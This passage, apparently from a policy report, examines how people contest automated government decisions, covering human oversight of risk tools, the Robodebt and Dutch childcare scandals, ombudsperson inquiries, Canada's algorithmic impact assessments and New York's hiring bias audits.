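Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can justify adopting a tool that nobody would trust by itself by saying that a person is watching it. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

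Green's example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in such scores, but it let judges use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. Green objects that judges often use this discretion in punitive and racially biased ways. He argues that if the court would not have accepted COMPAS without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence that oversight justified accepting it, and that it should have looked harder at the quality of the algorithm and at whether a score should affect a sentence at all.

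Two other studies of approvers' overrides in criminal justice give this argument some support. In a Kentucky bail study summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped to widen the racial gap in detention. *Risk Assessment Overrides* examines corrections officers who replace a tool's risk level with their own, and its subtitle gives the result as "Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction". In the formula's terms, these reviewers changed too many outputs that were right, or too few that were wrong.

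The shifting of blame also affects how reviewers behave. Martínez Cristóbal describes a Spanish official who disagrees with a risk score. If she overrides it and someone gets hurt, she alone answers for ignoring an official calculation, but if she follows it and someone gets hurt, her superiors treat the harm as a failure of the protocol or a statistical error. His evidence is mostly legal and sociological argument, not measurement, but the incentive he describes is easy to work out. As with a classifier, the reviewer's threshold for overriding depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for her. If a mistaken override would be nine times as bad for her as a mistaken agreement, she will override only when she is at least 90 percent sure that the tool is wrong. Even with all the facts and full authority, she may let most of the errors she notices go through.

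The Allegheny case is hard to reconcile with the claim that reviewers can't catch errors. The working conditions and the kind of error seem to explain why it differs from the other cases. The screeners had information that didn't come through the tool, and they knew how to use it. The mistakes were in the inputs, and the correct information was already in the county's records, whereas a judge who doubts a forecast of reoffending has nothing comparable to check it against. Disagreeing with the tool was also fairly easy. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case, but they still left about a third of such cases uninvestigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the tool more readily for Black families than for white ones, so the bias that Green fears from discretion did not show up there.

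Green's argument about legitimacy holds up better. Nobody at the county could have known in advance that its screeners would compensate for a fault nobody had noticed. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt the system. A deployer could produce such evidence by giving its reviewers old cases with some outputs deliberately falsified, then counting how many of the false outputs they change and how many of the true ones. That would measure a and b separately, which an override rate cannot do.

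### What people need from a review

Studies of approvers leave out the person affected by the decision, who on appeal has to supply the facts and the reasons for changing it. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter that accused them of an illegal holiday let, warned of a fine of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. The letter also mentioned that the city used AI to detect such lets. Amsterdam had designed a similar system but had not put it into use by January 2024.

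All 21 participants first wanted to know why the city had singled them out. The researchers then showed them a common type of technical explanation, a list of features and their weights, such as +3.87 for the street and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, but it did not help. One participant objected that such a probability "could be based on a thousand things" and asked which rule he had broken. Participants wanted a justification, meaning the rule, the evidence and a way to settle the matter. Most of those without experience in AI fairness had little idea what they would do with technical details about the model.

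Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who could deal with unclear cases and would listen. Many also asked for a third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city's reviewer would know far more than they did. Several thought that checking the system's output was the city's job in the first place. One proposed that officials discuss the reasons for a flag with the person before issuing any warning, which would give the official approving the warning the same information as an appeal reviewer.

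Few participants would have started by challenging the algorithm. Some would question it if it had flagged a home they had never rented out, because it is hard to prove that something didn't happen. Participants thought a group could challenge the algorithm more easily, because its members could compare cases and look for repeated errors. Participants were responding to an imagined letter, and most had professional backgrounds such as engineering or law, so people with less education or more at stake may need more help than the participants asked for.

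*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) looks at how people contested decisions on applications for land deeds near Chennai in India and for affordable housing around Boston. Neither process involved an algorithm. Applicants needed clear information about a decision to contest it, but information alone was not enough. They could contest decisions largely because NGO workers, lawyers and others in their community helped them through the process.

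The evidence is mixed on whether involving a person makes a decision seem fairer. In an experiment in Yurrita Semperena's thesis *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), explanations and a way to appeal improved people's view of the procedure or of the information they received, while human oversight had no detectable effect. A later study in the thesis found a benefit from human intervention, though people's judgments also depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model it used and where the data came from. The thesis's result for appeals is more encouraging than that of the earlier experiment on Facebook moderation, in which no appeal design made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal.

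### The cut-off behind the label

A RisCanvi validator decides whether "high" is the right label for an inmate, but other people set the score required for it. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit of the algorithm, reports that the full version of the tool had rated about 6 percent of released inmates who did not reoffend as high risk, and 81 percent of those who did reoffend as low or medium risk. For violent reoffending, the figures were 10 and 72 percent. The auditors concluded that the cut-offs prioritize avoiding false alarms and that no cut-off could do well on every measure. They advised against setting cut-offs by calculation alone, because the choice requires knowing how staff use the tool and what consequences a label has.

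Prison administrators have changed this balance before. A psychologist in the prison department told AlgorithmWatch that an update after 2014 adjusted the cut-offs to reduce false positives. She also said that the cut-offs differ by sex, age and nationality. A foreign inmate might well object to the use of nationality. A sympathetic validator could lower his label, but the same cut-off would still apply to other foreign inmates. Inmates can hardly challenge the score in court either, because judges treat the decision as the prison administration's, not the algorithm's.

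One remedy is to give some overseers power over the system and make sure they hear from the people who review cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes this arrangement for software that evaluates job applicants and may misjudge some because it transcribes their speech badly. The people who handle applications can ignore its evaluation and assess an applicant themselves. Two other groups, one responsible for the whole system and one for compliance, can stop the software, and the compliance group also proposes ways to make it fairer. All three groups must report to one another, so if reviewers repeatedly override the software for applicants with the same accent, someone able to act on the pattern could learn of it.

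A change at that level can also settle doubtful cases consistently. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data on about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to build a set of models that predicted reoffending better than RisCanvi's own model and about as well as one another. The models agreed about individual inmates much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Where they disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns. This resolves the doubt in favour of every inmate in that position, but it also rates some future reoffenders too low. A validator who agreed with that tradeoff could not apply it herself, because she sees only one model's result.

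## Ombudspersons and automated government decisions

A prison validator or fraud caseworker sees one file at a time and seldom learns whether the same fault has affected thousands of other people. An ombudsperson, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, is better placed to find out. Complaining is normally free and doesn't require a lawyer. The ombudsperson's recommendations usually do not bind the public body.

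### How an inquiry works

An ombudsperson opens an inquiry after a complaint or on her own initiative. She questions the agency, asks for its documents and may interview staff. She then decides whether there was maladministration, such as breaking the law, ignoring internal rules or failing to give reasons. If there was, she recommends a remedy and later checks what the agency did about it. She cannot cancel a debt or switch off a computer system herself.

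The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, handles complaints about EU institutions. A company that was refused an EU innovation grant complained to her that the experts reviewing its proposal had delegated the work to AI. According to a case summary in her office's *Search inquiries*, some of the experts admitted using AI, but only for ancillary tasks, and the agency explained in detail why this had not affected the result. Anjinho investigated the rules on evaluators' use of AI rather than the company's own case. In her opening letter, Anjinho (2026) gave the agency two weeks to hand over its internal documents.

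By the time Anjinho closed the inquiry in autumn 2026, the European Commission had limited experts to using AI for ancillary tasks and required them to document that use. Experts had to hand over the documentation only after a complaint, so Anjinho suggested that they supply it from the start. The company did not get its grant. Future applicants have a clearer rule to rely on, though Anjinho does not claim that her inquiry produced it.

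A tribunal member rules on one claimant's debt, whereas an ombudsperson may receive hundreds of complaints about the same system within a few months. Those complaints are no more representative than appeals are, but the ombudsperson can then ask the agency for figures on everyone the system affected, the rules the system follows and the legal advice behind it. In The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*, Anjinho says the advantage of her office is that it can "go beyond the immediate issue at hand".

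An ombudsperson depends on the agency to be candid about how its automated system works. Even with a legal power to demand documents, she has to know which ones exist, and the officials who answer her may be the people who designed or defended the system. Officials in Australia exploited this weakness during the Robodebt scheme.

### Income averaging and the burden of proof

Social security payments in Australia depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services checked the income that people had reported against tax records, which showed only their annual income. The program divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme.

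A student might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program counted A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The department asked her to prove otherwise and, if she couldn't, demanded repayment of the benefits she would have lost had she earned that money. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

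Robodebt contained a value tradeoff even though it had no risk score or adjustable threshold. When nobody had the payslips, the department could either risk missing a real overpayment or risk demanding money that was not owed, and it chose the second. If 600 of every 1,000 people with a discrepancy had reported their income correctly, and half of them could not find their payslips, the department would raise 300 false debts. Its records would show 300 people who had failed to answer and no errors.

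Placing the burden on recipients also made the scheme cheap to run. The proposal projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The version of the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the warning.

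### Tribunal decisions that corrected single debts

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, and he decided several later cases the same way. The department did not appeal. It accepted each result for the person concerned but continued to average other recipients' income.

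Decisions like Carney's corrected only individual cases. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the next recipient with the same argument couldn't cite them. An appeal by the department would have risked a published ruling against the whole method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended publishing first-level decisions with important legal conclusions. It also recommended that both departments have a system for bringing significant decisions to the attention of senior officials.

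### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

People also complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office told the Parliament of Australia that it received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, opened an investigation on his own initiative in January 2017. The department paused the system that month to fix some of the problems recipients were having.

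In April, Glenn (2017) criticised how the department had planned, tested and explained the system in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes his conclusion that the project had "shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual. He also considered the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). That was true only when someone had entered the right income for each fortnight, because the program otherwise used the average.

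Glenn did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The Canberra Times, citing the Royal Commission's findings, reports that his office had drafted a passage on legality but he left it out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission nonetheless describes him as having determined that the system complied with legislation and policy, so ministers and officials could plausibly have treated the report as clearance. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

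The department then resumed the program. The Australian Government counts 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards, and these later reviews covered most of the people the scheme targeted. In April 2019 Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, checked whether the department had acted on the eight recommendations in the 2017 report. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that the department had agreed to all of them and made "significant progress". The recommendations concerned the system's usability, transparency and fairness, so the department could carry them out and keep averaging income.

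### What the departments withheld

Glenn had not received honest answers. At a meeting on 16 January 2017, officials from the Department of Social Services did not mention their 2014 legal advice. In February the Ombudsman's office asked in writing for any legal advice on averaging, but the department left the 2014 advice out of its reply, according to Government News.

After a second request, the department sent the 2014 advice along with newer advice, which the Royal Commission found to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The department falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since 2014 and that the original warning therefore no longer applied. It withheld the instructions given to the lawyers for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that this claim was false.

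The Department of Human Services also withheld documents. Louise Macleod, an official from the Ombudsman's office, first saw emails about the scheme's possible illegality at the Royal Commission's hearings. She told the inquiry that the department "weren't participating in good faith" (The New Daily, 2023).

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled or attempted to mislead the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer her for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial. The Royal Commission had also made findings against other officials over their dealings with the Ombudsman, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by them.

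The deception explains only part of the failure. When Glenn published, he already had a document warning that averaging might be unlawful. The Royal Commission, quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*, blamed the departments for thwarting "one of the best opportunities" to end the scheme, but also pointed to deficiencies in the Ombudsman's processes. Glenn could have published his doubts about whether averaging was lawful, even though he had no power to settle the question.

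### How averaging ended

In 2019 two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. After Masterton sued, the department reduced her debt to zero, leaving the court little to decide in her case. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law.

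On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. Eight days later the court, with the government's agreement, declared Amato's debt invalid. The government later cancelled the debts based on averages and promised to repay the money.

Officials probably changed the system because they faced the prospect of losing in public and could no longer ignore legal advice. The court order can't have caused the change, which came just before it. The change came more than four years after the scheme began, 32 months after Carney's first ruling and 31 months after the Ombudsman's report. The lawsuits relied on much the same argument that Carney had already accepted, but they could have produced a public ruling for every other recipient to use.

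### Compensation and reform

Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily. The debts drove some recipients into severe hardship, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) explains that an earlier settlement of A$112 million did not account for the Royal Commission's later findings. In total, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well over twice the projected savings.

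The payments will be exempt from tax and income tests under a law that parliament passed in September 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. One dispute over the money remains, because the company that financed the lawsuit has appealed over its own share, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

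Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address the Ombudsman's dependence on candour. They include:

- a legal duty on heads of departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation
- a further power to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's
- oversight of a department's replies by its legal division
- a log of the Ombudsman's communications with the department

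The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman have since taken effect. They should make it harder to hide a document, but they don't require an Ombudsman to say that a scheme looks unlawful.

Two other recommendations concern automation itself. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions that would provide a clear path to review and let independent experts examine business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. The government accepted both recommendations at least in principle, but that does not mean such a body is operating.

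### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority, which administers childcare allowances, suspected fraud at a childminder agency in Eindhoven and stopped payments to families who used it. The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, investigated the treatment of 232 of these families. His August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), found that the tax authority had treated them unfairly and kept them waiting far too long for decisions on their objections. He recommended an apology and compensation. The government refused to pay at first and began compensating the families only in late 2019, after an advisory committee had sided with them.

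The worst financial damage came from the recovery rules. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share of the costs, the tax authority could reclaim the entire allowance for the year. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of her own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, so parents who appealed usually lost even when the result was plainly disproportionate.

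In a separate part of the scandal, the tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to estimate which applications were likely to contain errors, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority dropped that input in 2018, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

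The model influenced which parents staff checked, and the recovery rules determined what a parent lost if staff found something wrong. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but a parent whose check found a problem would still have had to repay everything. Gentler rules would have reduced the harm from each check but left non-Dutch parents facing more of them. The families in Van Zutphen's report had come under suspicion through the investigation of their childminder agency, so even a complete response to his findings might not have changed the model.

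Journalists, members of parliament and the families' lawyer kept up the pressure. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading and allowed the tax authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. This changed the recovery rules 26 months after the Ombudsman's report. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021, when the harshest recovery rule had already gone.

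### What an accepted recommendation is worth

Ombudspersons often report how many of their proposals agencies accept. In cases closed in 2024, EU institutions accepted 89 percent of the European Ombudsman's proposed solutions and 78 percent of her office's suggestions for improvement. The overall acceptance rate was 72 percent. If that figure covers the same proposals, formal recommendations, the only other kind, must have had a lower acceptance rate than the other two. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* counts a proposal as accepted if it received a positive reply, so the rate does not measure what the institutions did afterward.

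Robodebt shows the risk of relying on such figures. The department accepted all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations and carried out much of what they required, but kept using the unlawful calculation. A high acceptance rate may mean that an ombudsperson is persuasive, or that she recommends changes the agency doesn't mind making.

Evidence suggests that EU institutions have carried out some of the European Ombudsman's proposals. She credits her inquiries with better conflict-of-interest measures for experts who evaluate defence projects and a new policy on access to documents at the EU's cybersecurity agency, among other changes. None of these examples involves a change to an automated system. In a case closer to the subject, the Commission refused to follow her recommendation to reconsider releasing the social media platform X's assessment of its service's risks. Agence Europe's *European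 Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Ombudsman could only express regret and confirm her finding of maladministration.

### Inquiries into AI

Anjinho's most important AI inquiry concerns technical standards. The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that will help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A civil society organisation complained that these bodies don't have to reveal who works on the standards, don't publish minutes and don't represent affected interests evenly. Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

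Standards can settle questions such as how to test a system and how much error is tolerable. A person who later challenges a decision may find that the deployer followed an approved standard that she had no part in writing and whose authors she cannot identify. Greater openness in standard-setting would let outside groups object earlier, but it would not give them a vote.

Her other inquiries have also concerned the Commission's rules and openness, not the errors of a particular system. In October 2026 she closed one on the energy consumption of general-purpose AI models and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An earlier initiative was about how the Commission itself decides on and uses AI. At its close, the Ombudsman praised a document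 the Commission had published on its approach and asked it to think further about involving the public (European Ombudsman, *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative*).

Her office also handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54 percent more than the year before. It believes part of the rise came from AI tools suggesting the Ombudsman to people who wanted help. Almost two-thirds of the complaints fell outside her mandate, which makes patterns harder to spot.

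National ombudspersons deal more directly with automated decisions about individuals. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined software that cancelled jobseekers' payments. Parliament had given officials discretion to consider a person's circumstances, but the agencies had not updated the system to match and unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman ruled on legality, which Glenn had left open in 2017. But these cancellations had ended a year before he published the report, so it did not stop them.

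Finland provides a better example of an ombudsperson's finding contributing to change. In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman concluded that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked an adequate legal basis. A parliamentary committee had raised similar concerns, and both contributed to a new law that took effect three and a half years later, in May 2023. The law applies to every Finnish authority that automates its decisions, not only the tax administration. It allows automation only where no official needs to exercise discretion, or where an official has already done so. People must write the decision rules in advance, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can ask a human to reconsider it free of charge.

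## Algorithmic impact assessments, bias audits and public registers

In an algorithmic impact assessment, the deployer describes a system's likely effects and safeguards in a structured document, which it sometimes publishes. The assessment is supposed to happen before the system harms people, whereas an ombudsperson usually starts work afterwards. A bias audit measures how a system treats different groups, and a public register lists the systems an organisation uses.

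Impact assessments, audits and registers are not complaint procedures, but they could give complainants information that many of them lack. A claimant accused of fraud can hardly dispute a threshold she has never seen. If the agency has written down how many honest claimants it expects to accuse, and why it accepts that number, a charity or a journalist can dispute the figure on her behalf. An assessment may also trigger duties, such as outside review, that critics can hold the agency to. These documents help only if the deployer describes the tradeoff honestly and somebody reads the description while the system can still be changed.

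### Canada's questionnaire and impact levels

Canada's federal government has one of the most detailed schemes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, so adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system, whereas it can under Article 22 of the GDPR. The official responsible for the program must complete an assessment and publish the final results before the system is used.

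The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data, and the answers produce a raw impact score of up to 169. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. The tool takes 15 percent off the raw score only if a department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points (62 or more).

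The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four impact levels. The 2023 text of the directive attaches these duties to them:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
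| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department with a Level I system only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must explain individual refusals to the people concerned. At every level, it must test for unintended bias, monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. The government has revised the directive since 2023, and *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems.

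### Scoring an invented fraud detector

Suppose a department plans to use software that scores disability benefit claims for possible fraud. Payments stop while staff investigate any claim above the threshold. The department's answers might produce these scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
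| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 92 |

The raw score is 92/169, or 54 percent, which makes this a Level III system. It stays there if the department has 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd point qualifies it for a 15 percent deduction, which lowers the score to 92 × 0.85 = 78.2, or 46 percent. That moves the system to Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision and the deputy head doesn't have to approve the launch. In an older version of the tool, a department could earn one point by promising to log when staff overrode the software, so that promise could be enough to remove the requirement for a human decision.

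The score is also a weak guide to the value tradeoff. The department could set its fraud threshold at 0.9 or 0.6 and give the same answers to most of the questions, although the lower threshold would stop payments to many more honest claimants. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024) lists the Secretariat's proposed questions, and none of those on the algorithm, the decision or its impact covers the threshold or the rate of each kind of error. One covers how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone, but it combines both errors in a single rating, and choosing a threshold requires comparing them.

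Departments score themselves and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but it also lets a department lower its impact score by not finding out the answers to questions about risk.

### A benefits assessment with "No trade-offs"

A Canadian assessment shows what an outsider can and cannot learn from such a document. Officials recalculate an unemployment benefit when new information arrives about the claim, and they have about 300,000 recalculations to do each year. Employment and Social Development Canada, the responsible department, trained a model to predict whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program could then close the cases with no predicted change and give officers more time for the rest.

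Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* answers "No trade-offs" to a question about trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's objectives, and adds that the model serves both. But in a later answer, the department wrote that the worst case would be to classify a claim as unchanged when the person was due a higher benefit. The program is therefore accepting some risk of underpaying people in return for a smaller backlog. This tradeoff may well be reasonable, since a long backlog also delays money that people are owed.

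The same answer states that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90 percent of the claims it labels as unchanged are unchanged. In that case, if the program closed 100,000 claims, 10,000 should have had a different benefit, some higher and some lower. It could also mean that the model finds 90 percent of all unchanged claims, which would not measure how many others it wrongly closes. An advocate for unemployed people could use this passage to ask for the missing figures, starting with how many people missed out on a higher benefit.

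Other parts of the form are less useful. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the effects on people's rights would be small. It had consulted no one outside government. The system's raw score of 30 put it at only Level I, so the department did not have to notify claimants or obtain a peer review.

As safeguards, staff randomly checked claims the model predicted would stay the same, and an officer would do the recalculation if the claimant asked about her file. But a claimant who doesn't know that software closed her recalculation has little reason to ask. The people harmed by what the department called the worst-case error are therefore among the least likely to report it.

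### Who can object, and when departments must reassess

The Canadian directive gives the public no formal right to object to an assessment. Departments should fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but they publish the second version as the final result. By then the software exists, and changing the threshold or dropping the project is more expensive and more embarrassing.

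Outside experts can object earlier if the system reaches Level II, because the department must then commission a peer review and publish the review or a plain-language summary of it before launch. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends involving affected groups "where possible". The questionnaire also asks whether consultation revealed concerns and how the department will deal with them. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67, or 87 percent, and receive the full deduction.

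Departments have to review and update an assessment on a schedule they choose, and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The tool's guidance suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems and for those that affect many people. Neither a complaint nor a series of successful appeals triggers a review. It is unclear whether moving a threshold counts as a change in functionality, even though it may affect thousands of people.

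The Secretariat oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board can impose consequences on institutions that break the rules. Someone who notices that a department never published an assessment can report this to the Secretariat, but the directive gives her no right to a ruling. If she is a claimant, she can challenge the decision in her case through any existing appeal process.

### How many assessments exist, and whether they change anything

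Departments were slow to publish their assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that they had at first submitted only one, and that National Defence had failed to complete one it should have. By August 2024 there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group.

The number cannot fairly be compared with the 409 systems listed in Canada's first federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the register, found that departments used 86 percent of the systems internally, for purposes such as searching documents or summarising text. Many of these make no decision about anyone's rights or benefits and need no assessment. Calculating a useful compliance rate would require a count of the systems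 that need one.

In December 2023 Canada's immigration department told Parliament that it had published more assessments than any other department and that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. It had also received a perfect score for compliance in a government management review. The reply, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), is good evidence that the department was completing the required steps, but it gives no example of an assessment that led officials to change a system.

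Evidence of such changes is hard to find. A department might alter a design while filling in the form, and the published version would show only the improved result. Research on other kinds of government impact assessment gives some reason for pessimism. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, reports that officials often do the minimum and start late, when there is little room to consider alternatives. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, ask how organisations respond once they have the evidence. They studied a community-led assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. During the pilot, a newspaper covered it on its front page, so the city faced public scrutiny as well as the assessors' findings.

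### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants:

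| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

Auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, following the "four-fifths rule" in US federal hiring guidelines. In this example, women have a ratio of 0.88 when applicants are compared by sex alone, and Black applicants have a ratio of 0.87 when they are compared by race alone. The low ratio for Black women appears only when sex and race are combined, which is why the city requires auditors to report ratios for the combined groups.

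The impact ratio compares selection rates, so it can miss differences in error rates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 400 of each are qualified, and the tool selects 400 of each. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if all the selected men are qualified and only half the selected women are, the tool has rejected 200 qualified women and no qualified men. An applicant who thinks the employer rejects too many good candidates to avoid a few bad ones will find nothing about that tradeoff in the audit.

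Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.70 has to publish the figure but doesn't have to change the tool or stop using it. The effect is supposed to come from other people using the result, for example in a discrimination lawsuit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents on behalf of applicants. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13, or about 5 and 3 percent. These figures don't establish that almost all the employers were breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law did not cover it, since the city's rules count a tool only if it replaces human judgment or carries enough weight in the decision. The employer makes that assessment first and doesn't have to publish it, so an applicant who finds no audit can't tell which explanation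 is right.

An employer has good reason to read the law narrowly. Publishing a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence against the employer, while not publishing has no consequences unless the city investigates.

New York City has rarely enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, effectively. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*,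 an online summary.

The department has promised to enforce the law more actively, and DLA Piper, a law firm, warned employers in January 2026 to prepare for stricter enforcement. This would help with employers that clearly have to publish an audit, but less with those that say a recruiter makes the decision rather than the software. Uber's argument about its two fraud investigators raised the same difficulty under Article 22 of the GDPR.

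### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The EU will require a wider kind of assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies, and to private companies providing public services, that use most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk. It also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment has to describe:

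- how and how often they will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect
- what harm it could do to those groups
- how people will oversee it
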